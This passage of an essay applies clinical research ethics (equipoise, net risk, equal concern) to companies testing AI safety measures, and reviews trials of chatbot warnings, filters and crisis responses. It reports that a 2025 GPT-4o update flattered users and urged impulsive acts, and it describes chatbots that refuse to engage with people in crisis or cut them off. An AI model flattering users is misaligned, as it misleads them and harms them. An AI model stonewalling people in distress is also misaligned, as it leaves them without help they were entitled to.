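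Treating research as a separate activity also requires knowing when someone is doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes a hospital that gives a checklist to half its nurses and compares how their patients do. The hospital could call this research or just an effort to improve care, and whether it needs the patients' consent may depend on which it is. Some writers want medicine to build much more research into ordinary treatment. Jansen's *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise* opposes this and defends the distinction between research and practice. Software companies built research into their ordinary products long ago, which is why TikTok could call its holdout a routine check.

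### One warning, two procedures

To approve or reject a study, an ethics committee needs something more definite than a ban on exploitation. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps of two competing procedures for making that decision.

Suppose a chatbot shows a warning when a user's questions suggest that the person is taking two medicines that don't mix. The company recruits 10,000 adults who agree to take part, withholds the warning from half of them for a month, and sends everyone a weekly questionnaire about what they took and how they felt. It includes only combinations that cause nothing worse than a day of nausea. Experts agree that the warning helps but not on how much. At most, they think, it spares 2 people in 1,000 a bad day each month, so the trial would make up to 10 of the 5,000 people without it sick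 for a day. (The example is invented.)

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, who is not the Miller of Miller and Brody, devised **component analysis**. The committee takes the study apart and asks of each part whether it might directly benefit the participants. The warning might, so the committee asks three things about giving or withholding it:

- whether there is clinical equipoise;
- whether both options are consistent with competent care;
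- whether the risks are reasonable given the possible benefits to participants.

The questionnaire doesn't benefit the people who fill it in, so the committee asks whether the company has kept the burden as small as good science allows, and whether the knowledge gained justifies that burden. A further limit on risk applies to vulnerable participants. The study passes only if every part passes, and a benefit from one part can't make up for a risk in another. The questionnaire would probably pass. Withholding the warning fails, even though the harm is small, because the experts agree that people are better off with the warning.

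David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the **net risks test** as a replacement, which doesn't sort the parts into kinds. The committee first has the company reduce every risk it can, for instance by cutting the month to two weeks if that would be long enough. It then asks whether each part's possible benefit to participants makes up for its risk. If not, the part carries a net risk, and the committee asks whether that risk is low enough and whether the value of the knowledge justifies it. Finally, it adds up the net risks of all the parts and checks that the total isn't excessive.

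The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three forms of net risk. The questionnaire poses an absolute net risk, since it takes up people's time and intrudes on their privacy without benefiting them. Going without the warning poses a relative net risk, because a better option is available. People who report their medicines every week might also assume that somebody is checking them and stop asking their pharmacist, which would be an indirect net risk. A committee might well decide that learning whether such warnings work justifies a 1 in 500 chance of a day's nausea, plus four questionnaires.

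The table shows what each procedure would probably say about this trial and three variations on it.

| What the company does with 5,000 users for a month | What experts think of the warning | Component analysis | Net risks test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the warning to test it | Divided on whether it helps | Passes | Passes |
| Withholds the warning to test it | Agree that it prevents some nausea | Fails | Passes |
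| Withholds the warning to test it | Agree that it prevents some fatal bleeding | Fails | Fails |
| Withholds the warning to see how people word their questions without it | Agree that it prevents some nausea | Could pass | Passes |

The last row illustrates an objection that Miller and Brody make to component analysis. The company is no longer testing the warning, so the committee can treat the month without it as a research procedure and weigh its risks against the knowledge gained. Each user runs the same risk as in the second row, but the committee may reach a different verdict. Miller and Brody's example is a study that leaves people with major depression untreated for six weeks while researchers scan their brains. Component analysis might allow this but would forbid a six-week placebo trial of a new antidepressant, even though people in the placebo group might benefit from believing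 they were getting treatment.

Weijer and Paul Miller could close the gap by forbidding any research procedure that compromises a participant's health. But that would also rule out vaccine studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a curable disease, which Franklin Miller and Brody think are acceptable with consent and careful monitoring.

The net risks test treats similar risks the same way, but it makes a committee's job harder. Any net risk is too much in ordinary treatment, as *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains, but in research a committee has to estimate the size of the risk and decide whether it is low enough. The test sets no threshold for that decision. Weijer and Paul Miller's reply, *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), lists five things a rival to component analysis must do and argues that the net risks test does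 none of them. One of the five, explaining how physicians may offer a trial to their own patients, doesn't apply to a company. The criticism seems fair on another, which is to define standards that different committees could apply consistently.

Bernabe and colleagues think both procedures mix up four tasks: identifying what might go wrong, judging how much each harm matters, reducing the risks, and making the decision. They would leave the first task largely to the people running the study, who have the expertise, and have the committee put explicit weights on the harms so that members can see where they disagree. This is sensible advice for a company too, provided that someone outside the company checks its list of possible harms. A company that left fatal drug combinations off the list would move its trial from the third row of the table to the second.

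### Equal concern without a doctor

London defends equipoise by giving the reason for it that TikTok's manager assumed didn't exist. If equipoise came from the doctor's role, a physician would need it to run a study, but an economist could run the same study without it, even though the participants would face the same risks. London thinks this is absurd, and that the requirement must come from something that everyone who experiments on people owes them.

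He proposes a principle of equal concern, under which a study must not undermine any participant's standing as the moral and political equal of the other participants and of the people the research is meant to serve. To apply it, he separates two kinds of interest. People's *basic* interests are in the physical and mental capacities and the freedoms they need to form, pursue and change a plan for their lives. Their *personal* interests are in whatever they happen to want from life, which differs from one person to the next.

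Three rules follow. Researchers must reduce every risk, to either kind of interest, to the minimum that useful research requires. When sickness or another danger threatens a participant's basic interests, that person must get care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend as best. This second rule is London's version of clinical equipoise. Any remaining risks to basic interests must be no greater than those society lets people take in similar public service, such as volunteer firefighting.

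The distinction makes London less strict than he sounds. He would allow a placebo in a trial of a baldness cure even though effective treatments exist, because going without one affects mostly personal interests. He could probably allow the month without the nausea warning too, so he largely agrees with Miller and Brody about minor cases. They disagree about conditions such as major depression. His rules would let TikTok withhold a 60-minute reminder from most adults quite freely, but the company could withhold a safer feed from a depressed teenager only if some experts honestly thought the old one was at least as good. The comparison with firefighters also counts against the holdout, because firefighters know what they have signed up for.

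It is less certain that a company has to accept the principle. London derives it from what the basic institutions of a decent society owe their members, and a video app is arguably a private business that owes its customers only honesty and whatever it promised them. But the principle still seems to apply, because it governs research and the company chose to do research. The people in the holdout ran whatever risk the old feed carried so that TikTok could decide what to give everybody else, and equal concern is meant for that sort of relationship.

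Paul Miller and Weijer start from the doctor's duty, but Schwab (2004), in *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment*, quotes them as saying that clinical equipoise also serves the state's need "to protect its citizens from harm". That need could give a state reason to restrain an app as well as a hospital.

An awkward consequence of equal concern is that TikTok would have treated all its users as equals if it had never built the safer feed, because it would have protected none of them.

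### Participants who don't mind

Veatch thinks the uncertainty that matters is the patient's, not the specialists'. Whether a treatment is better depends partly on who is taking it. Drowsiness is dangerous for someone who operates heavy machinery but welcome to an insomniac. A bald man who hates nausea may strongly prefer a chemotherapy that causes hair loss to one that causes nausea, even if every specialist considers them equal. A patient may also remain indifferent between treatments long after the specialists have come to prefer one.

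In 2002 Veatch argued that only this indifferent patient can reasonably agree to random assignment. In *The Irrelevance of Equipoise* (2007) he dropped even that condition, since people may knowingly risk getting the option they like less for the good of science. He required only that their consent be informed and free and that nobody exploit them. Schwab objects more mildly that Paul Miller and Weijer's account does not directly mention patients' views, even though patients' bodies are at stake.

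Veatch's position also offers a way around Gifford's objection that equipoise can end before a trial has produced enough evidence to set policy. If the early results favor one treatment, Veatch would tell new recruits about the trend and let them decide whether to enroll. Some people who used to favor the losing treatment may now be close to indifferent between the two.

A chatbot company could try the same thing by recruiting people who find warnings patronizing and would switch them off anyway. These people would not think they lost anything by being in the control group. But warnings are also least likely to work on them, so the trial might find no effect even if the warning protected everyone else. Veatch concedes that volunteers may be unusual and replies that no sample is perfect. The problem is worse for safety measures, because people's willingness to go without a measure may be closely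 related to how much it would help them.

Veatch's view is among the most permissive in medicine, but it is one of the strictest for a company that runs A/B tests on people who don't know about them, because it justifies an experiment entirely by the subjects' agreement to take part.

### Withheld compared with what?

Each of these standards compares what participants get with a better alternative they might have had. That alternative is often unclear, and in the 1990s medical researchers were divided over what it was.

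In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT made pregnant women with HIV less likely to pass the virus to their babies. When mothers took it during pregnancy and labor and newborns took it afterward, about 8% of babies became infected, compared with about 25% on a placebo. But this treatment cost around $800 per mother and part of it had to be given through a drip, so most poor countries could not use it. Researchers, many funded by the US government, then tested a short course of AZT pills in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and gave the control groups a placebo.

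Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in 1997 that these trials were unethical. They said that an effective treatment already existed, that no American researcher could have given pregnant women a placebo at home, and that the studies could have compared the short course with the long one. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control, defended the trials. They said that women in those countries would otherwise have received no AZT at all, and that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing. In the Bangkok trial, about 9% of babies became infected in the short-course group, compared with 19% in the placebo group.

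The women on placebo had been denied something that might have saved their babies if the standard is the best proven care, but the trial had taken nothing from them if the standard is the care they would otherwise have got. Neither standard is satisfactory on its own. London notes that during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, patients in the United States were treated in intensive care units, which hardly existed in West Africa. If researchers had needed to match that care, they could never have tested anything a West African clinic could use. But under the second standard, people who would otherwise have got nothing are the easiest to mistreat, since any trial leaves them no worse off.

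In 2026, concerns about equipoise halted a hepatitis B vaccine trial that the US health department was planning in Guinea-Bissau, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*.

Varmus and Satcher could point to an obstacle outside the trial, because the long course was too expensive for the countries concerned. A company that has already built a filter usually can't, because copying software to one more user costs almost nothing. If the filter is running for most users, the rest would have it too if not for the experiment. The company itself decides what they "would have got anyway", so it can't use that to justify withholding the filter. It has a better case before release, when no user has the filter and the company may have real doubts about whether the filter works or will crash the app. It can also have a case if the filter is expensive to run,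 say because a second large model has to read every message.

Human review is different because it may be scarce. Suppose a company's filter flags 1,000 conversations a day as possible emergencies, but its staff can read only 200. However the company chooses the 200, the other 800 go unread. Choosing by lottery gives the company a control group without reducing the number of people it helps, and if the flagged conversations all look equally urgent, nobody has much reason to object.

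Conversations will rarely look equally urgent. Suppose staff can reach 200 of 1,000 conversations a day, 100 of the 1,000 are real emergencies, and a simple ranking would put 80 of those in the top 200. A lottery would catch 20 on average, so on a typical day the trial would leave 60 people in danger whom the staff could have reached. The company should therefore hold the lottery only among conversations it can't tell apart by urgency.

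The scarcity may also be the company's own doing. Lurie and Wolfe argued that poor countries went without AZT because of the prices drug companies charged, and that medical researchers shouldn't treat the result as a standard of care. A rich company that employs too few reviewers has made a budget decision. It can fairly run a lottery for the places it has, but it can't cite the shortage as though it were outside its control.

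### Fairness in trials of medical AI

The baseline problem arises concretely in trials of medical AI. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts about it, including ophthalmologists, ethicists and patient advocates, in two surveys and a meeting. The experts considered a trial of software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness, and gives an immediate result without a specialist. In the trial, researchers randomly assign young people with diabetes to either the software or an eye-care professional, and count how many get screened. Earlier work had found that young people from minority groups and poorer families were less likely to have the recommended screening and more likely to have the disease.

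Software that is less accurate than an ophthalmologist is worse care for a teenager who would otherwise have seen one, but it could save the sight of a teenager who would have seen nobody. The experts disagreed about which comparison mattered. Several wanted to know how the software performed against an ophthalmologist, to see whether wider access made up for any loss of accuracy, while a few thought it could be valuable without being as good. They recommended comparing such tools with existing standards of care, but that doesn't settle which patients' existing care should be the standard.

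The panel worked from seven principles endorsed by the National Institutes of Health, none of which mentions equipoise by name. Miller and Brody draw on the same framework for their standard of non-exploitation. One of the seven is fair selection of participants, but the panel also worried about what would follow a successful trial. If the software proved good enough, there might be "tiers of care", with specialists for people in well-funded clinics and AI for everyone else. A chatbot company could create similar tiers by proving that its filter is adequate and then reserving its human reviewers for paying customers.

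Some of the young people in the trial will screen positive and then not go to a specialist, and the researchers want to know how many. One panelist thought it debatable whether the researchers could "just sit back and watch" or had to step in and make the appointments. A company that withholds a filter from a control group has the same problem if it runs the filter silently on that group, as it might well do to find out what the filter would have caught. It then has a list of people whose messages the filter flagged and who got no help. Before the trial begins, the company needs to decide who will read that list, how often, and how much danger a person must be in before someone steps in, even if that means losing the person's data.

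## Whether there is honest doubt that AI safety measures work

Most standards for trials give a company more freedom to withhold a safety measure if informed people doubt that it helps. Any company can say it has doubts, so the evidence that matters comes from studies that tried such measures on people. Some of the best-known experiments on chatbots and well-being test what happens when people use a chatbot more, less or differently, not whether a safety measure works. These experiments can show that there is a harm to prevent, but not that a particular warning or filter prevents it.

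### Giving people a chatbot, or taking it away

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these trials, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a voice with a professional manner, or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss a daily topic that was personal, impersonal or their own choice. On average, the 981 people who finished were very slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, and socialized slightly less with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every group used it and the researchers couldn't rule out other causes such as the time of year.

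People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but as with the reset button, people having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. The trial also lost most of its participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people were recruited, so the trial's results leave out 1,558 of them, some of whom may have quit because they didn't like how the chatbot was affecting them.

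Comparing the professional voice with text comes close to testing a safety measure, because that voice was roughly a less warm chatbot, and reducing warmth is an obvious way to keep people from growing attached. Yet heavy users of the professional voice socialized less and showed more signs of compulsive use than heavy users of text. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that a colder chatbot is safer, since participants were assigned a voice at random but were not assigned to heavy use at random.

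In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants used AI for work and practical questions, not for company. Even so, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

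Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some of the effect may come from their expectations. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who were offered an $80 bonus for staying. The researchers corrected for this and got similar results. Everyone had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users would presumably refuse to do.

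This trial tested use of the product, but it bears on one safety measure, a limit on use. It gives a company some reason to think a limit could help, but it casts doubt on the most obvious kind, a daily cap, because people who spent more time on AI each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did. People with older accounts did gain more. A company that capped its own chatbot also couldn't block other companies' chatbots, so its users might move to a product with fewer safety measures. Zhao and colleagues blocked the alternatives to prevent this switching, so their trial can't show how often it would happen.

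The evidence on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is also unsettled. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. After 21 days, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, another such service, to lower well-being. But the study followed people who had chosen to use the service, and it lost 743 of its 1,182 participants before the second survey about a year later. Neither study tests a time limit or a break reminder. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely changed daily use, so a gentle reminder may have little effect.

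### Warnings that change minds but not behavior

Researchers have also run randomized trials of actual safety measures, and the results are discouraging. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the person's side. Chance decided which banner stayed above the chat:

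- no banner;
- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human;
- a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong;
- the same warning, plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and think it less objective. But people who saw them were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and were no more willing to apologize or make amends.

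Before the trial, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would care about. They estimated that the fullest warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. An expert could still honestly expect a small benefit, but would find it hard to expect a large one, at least from one conversation with this sort of chatbot.

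A warning could also do harm by making people feel protected, or by leading them to assume that anything without a warning is safe. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) found hints of this in *Safety Nudges*. They built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each chatbot reply for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts, then puts a small colored label under the reply. They tested it for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. The extension checked replies in both weeks but showed the labels only in the second.

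Afterward, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week than in the first, and one said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." That comfort may be misplaced, because when the researchers tried the checker on 100 conversations they had labeled, it agreed with them 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. An independent human reader agreed with them 71% of the time, so these problems aren't easy for people to identify either.

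The study tests a safety measure, but as the researchers acknowledge, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of anything else that changed between the weeks. For example, people had just answered a survey about AI risks when the labels appeared. People challenged or checked 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Randomly choosing who saw the labels in the second week would have been a better design, and it would have taken almost no extra work because the extension could already hide them.

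*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot was itself the safety measure. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited about 7,400 people who had just had a toxic comment removed to talk with a chatbot about how they behaved online. The 893 who agreed were randomly assigned either to have the conversation or to hear nothing more. In the second half of the trial, the chatbot asked broad questions instead of bringing up the removed comment, and about a third of those conversations included some self-reflection. Some people promised to do better. But over the following four weeks, the researchers found no significant difference from the control group in how toxic people's comments were or in how many people had another comment removed.

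This measure risks making angry people angrier by having a machine lecture them. One participant asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" But the researchers found no significant increase in abuse either. They ran the trial in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. The worst offenders were the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot, while those who had good conversations may have had little bad behavior to give up. So an expert could reasonably hope that a more capable chatbot, or one that the worst offenders would listen to, would work better.

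Some trials appear to test safety measures but have no group using the same system without them. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience*, compared two versions of Woebot, a mental health app made by their employer. For two weeks, 81 people used a version that wrote its replies with a language model, and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The generative version had several safety measures, including instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice and a filter for harmful content. People were about equally satisfied with both versions, and the team found no breach of its rules in the 2,207 generated replies.

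Everyone who had the generative version also had its safety measures, though, so the trial compares two products and can't isolate the effect of the measures. It was too small for statistical comparisons, as Campellone and colleagues say, and it excluded people who had a suicide plan or a recent attempt, for whom the measures matter most. Finding no breaches in 2,207 replies is also limited evidence that the app reliably follows its rules, because there would be a 5% chance of that result even if 1 reply in 740 broke them (0.99865^2,207). At that rate, an app that sent a million replies a day would break its rules about 1,350 times a day.

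### What to do when someone mentions suicide

Experts disagree sharply about how a chatbot should respond to a person in crisis. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists criticized chatbots for not assessing the danger properly and not connecting people to crisis services. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. By contrast, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some companies, afraid of liability, have their chatbots refuse to engage and just give a hotline number. A teenager who is opening up for the first time may feel brushed off and not try again.

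Several of the people who argue that referrals could make people in distress stop confiding in a chatbot have worked for Microsoft, which sells one. They offer reasoning and examples rather than a trial, and a survey they cite provides some evidence against their argument. Most of the adults in it who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. Their concern is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that referrals make people stop confiding.

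There is better evidence that people ignore automated referrals. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a tool that pointed people at risk of suicide to places they could get help. In the follow-up survey, nobody reported using any of them. The most common reason, given in 46% of responses, was that people didn't think it would help. By contrast, *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports that 120 of 247 young people contacted the service or person that a human counselor had recommended. The two services served different people, so having a human make the referral may not explain the whole difference.

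People who call a crisis line seem to benefit. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. The main doubt is therefore whether a chatbot's message gets anyone to call. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers turned down a chatbot's suggestions of outside help up to ten times and recorded how long it kept making them. This shows how persistent the chatbot is, but not whether its persistence makes people more or less likely to seek help.

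The harshest response is to end the conversation. Clare, a mental health app, directs users in severe distress to hotlines and blocks them from further use, according to *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*. Its makers chose to flag too many people rather than too few, and human moderators review the flags.

Without that review, even an accurate filter would mostly stop the wrong people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a person in crisis, and that a filter catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 people in crisis and 1,998 others. If the filter only displays a phone number, those 1,998 people lose a few seconds. If it ends the conversation, it turns away about 21 people with legitimate requests for every person in crisis it catches.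 It also turns away the person in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which some policies already require, could also backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that the reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. The Independent quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that people confide in chatbots partly because they believe a non-human won't judge or tease them. If so, a reminder may not weaken their attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues found no harm from a similar notice, but their participants were paid to have one short conversation with a chatbot they had no history with, so the finding is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every night for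 a year.

A safety measure that abruptly changes how an AI companion talks may hurt users who are attached to it, even if they would be better off in the long run. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that people who had grown used to a companion's attention and affection could suffer when its behavior changed. In Phang and colleagues' survey, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than other users over changes to its voice or personality. Neither finding comes from a randomized trial, but together they give a company some reason to worry about such measures.

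### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run automated tests on the update and had experienced staff chat with it. It then ran a small A/B test with users that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the favorable test results.

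OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so the test was likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks before release measured it. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account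 gives figures from the A/B test.

OpenAI wasn't testing a safety measure, but suppose the flattering version had been the standard one and OpenAI had tested a more candid version to protect users from bad advice. The same A/B test would probably have shown that people liked the candid version less. OpenAI could then have dropped a useful safety measure while sincerely believing that the evidence was against it.

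A trial that tracks the wrong outcome can also make a useless measure look effective. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot, nearly everyone who tried the Safety Nudges labels felt more aware of harms, and some of the Reddit users promised to reform. A company that measured only these outcomes could have reported all three measures as successes.

### Honest doubt and pretext

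There is honest doubt about warning labels, reminders that a chatbot isn't human, and chatbots that try to reform abusive commenters. The trials of these measures found little or no effect on the outcomes that matter, so a company that withheld one from half its users would probably not deprive them of much. There is also honest doubt about time limits and break reminders, because the studies reviewed here test them only indirectly and a limit could push people toward a worse product.

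The therapists disagree with Kaveladze and colleagues about what chatbots get wrong when responding to crisis messages, but both want a chatbot to find out how much danger the person is in and help them reach someone. A company could therefore randomize people in distress between a chatbot that gives only a hotline number and one that gives the number and keeps talking. It could even test leaving out a banner, as long as the chatbot still responded properly. But it couldn't honestly include a group whose chatbot ignored the crisis, because neither side would recommend that for anyone.

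The same reasoning applies to a filter that stops a chatbot from giving suicide instructions to someone who says they plan to use them. The lack of a randomized trial is no reason to doubt that the filter is needed. Experts can reasonably disagree about how strict to make it, since a very strict filter would also turn away nurses, novelists and people who want to talk about how they feel. After April 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim to be unsure whether the update that made its chatbot flatter users was good for them, though it could honestly be unsure how to make a chatbot more candid without upsetting people who are attached to it.

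The best clue to whether a company's stated doubt is a pretext is what it measures. Suppose a company says it is withholding a crisis message because the message might stop people from confiding. It takes that doubt seriously if it checks whether distressed users keep talking and whether they find help elsewhere. If it counts daily active users instead, it was probably more worried about losing customers.

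## Is it worse to test a policy than to impose it on everyone?

A company that is unsure whether a safety measure works can skip the trial and give every user the version it guesses is best. Companies do this all the time, and it rarely causes a scandal, even though users haven't agreed to it and nobody knows how it will affect them. If the company instead gives each version to half its users and compares the results, people complain that it is treating them like guinea pigs.

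The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, considers this reaction a moral mistake and calls it the "A/B illusion". Applied to two versions of a chatbot, the argument goes like this:

1. The company may give everyone version A.
2. The company may give everyone version B.
3. Nobody knows which is better.
4. So the company may assign people to A or B at random and find out.

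Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris gave the example of a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement and wonders whether telling them what colleagues their age are saving would help. She may include this information in the yearly letter to everyone, or leave it out, on a hunch alone. But if she includes it in every letter and savings rise, she won't know whether the information was the cause. If she includes it in only half the letters, she will find out, and every employee will still get a letter she could have sent to the whole staff.

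In a similar real case, Pearson Education randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two of which showed students encouraging messages. According to Meyer's slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, students who saw no encouragement attempted 212 problems, compared with 156 and 174 for the two kinds of message. Online commenters called the test unethical, and one compared the researchers to Nazis. If Pearson had skipped the test and encouraged every student, it would probably have made the software worse without anyone objecting.

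The argument can be extended to say that testing can be a duty, not just permissible. In her blog post *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) considers a company like Facebook that has seen conflicting evidence on whether its product harms users. She thinks the company would be shirking its responsibility if it ignored that evidence and didn't try to find out.

Meyer also limits the argument. The risk must be low, and the people who run the test must be among those who stand to benefit. The test must study the effects of the company's own practices, not an unrelated scientific question or a way to get more money from users. The company may skip consent only if asking would spoil the results. Meyer also favors outside review and telling people afterward. If a company gets an important result and doesn't act on it, she thinks it may have to tell users what it found.

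### When the company thinks one version is safer

The third premise fails for many tests of safety measures. According to Meyer's slides, the argument applies only if neither option is objectively superior or subjectively preferred, and if treating people unequally for a while is acceptable. A company that has already moved most users to a new version, as TikTok had, usually thinks the new version is better.

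The company might reply that it doesn't need the third premise, because it had no duty to invent the filter and everyone used the product without it for years. On this view, the company is allowed to give everyone the old version even if the new one is safer, and if so, surely it is allowed to give it to only a few users.

This argument doesn't work. Its first premise was true before the company built the filter, but it may not be true afterward. Suppose a landlord has ten apartments, and the law doesn't require smoke alarms. He buys ten alarms and installs nine, but leaves the last one in its box to see whether alarms do any good. He was allowed to install none, perhaps because alarms cost money. But he has already paid for the tenth alarm, so cost no longer justifies leaving the tenth tenant without one. This is even clearer for a finished filter, which costs almost nothing to copy.

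The company can still argue that the knowledge is worth the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it thinks a filter has an 80% chance of preventing 30 crises a month per million users and a 20% chance of causing 30. For every million users who go without the filter for a month, the company should expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 extra crises. If it were only 55% confident that the filter helps, it should expect 3, and at 50% it should expect none.

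Avoiding giving a harmful filter to hundreds of millions of people might justify eighteen crises. But this argument is about how much risk some users may bear for others, which is what the net risks test is for. Meyer's argument was attractive because nobody was expected to lose anything. Taken strictly, that premise holds only at exactly 50%, which is Fried's knife edge again. A company can strengthen the premise by using Freedman's version and showing that informed experts disagree, but it would have to ask them.

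The conclusion can also fail when all three premises are true. A country may not know whether it is safer for everyone to drive on the left or on the right, but randomly assigning a side to each driver would be more dangerous than either. Some safety measures have a milder form of this problem. For example, a filter for abusive messages may protect people only if it runs on the accounts of those who send the abuse.

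Veatch's point about patients' preferences applies here too. Surgeons once ran a trial that randomly assigned women with breast cancer to have either the whole breast or only the tumor removed, and a woman who preferred one operation had a good reason not to enroll.

### Badges and posters

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether people object to experiments in this way. Participants read short stories about decisions in nine domains and rated how appropriate each decision was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

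In the first story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Some participants read that he has a safety checklist printed on the back of doctors' ID badges. Others read that he hangs the checklist on a poster in every procedure room. The rest read that he runs an experiment that randomly assigns each patient to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The 413 participants gave the badge an average rating of 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. It made no noticeable difference when the story added that, after a year, the director would give all patients whichever method saved more lives.

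The pattern was weaker outside medicine, but it appeared in stories about genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans, hiring health workers, poverty and teachers' well-being. It didn't appear in one about basic income. In the retirement story, about 19% of people objected to each policy, but 37% objected to testing them against each other. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference, and staff at a large American health system disliked the medical experiments about as much as everyone else.

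### The dessert problem

A rival group of researchers thinks people don't object to experiments as such. In *Critical condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people to judge either a company's policy changes or experiments that tested them. When people accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception. If anything, they found an experiment more acceptable than the least acceptable policy it tested.

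In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn says people don't mind if an employer pays some staff €5 to go to the gym and pays others nothing. They do mind if it fines some staff for not going, but only because they hate the fine itself.

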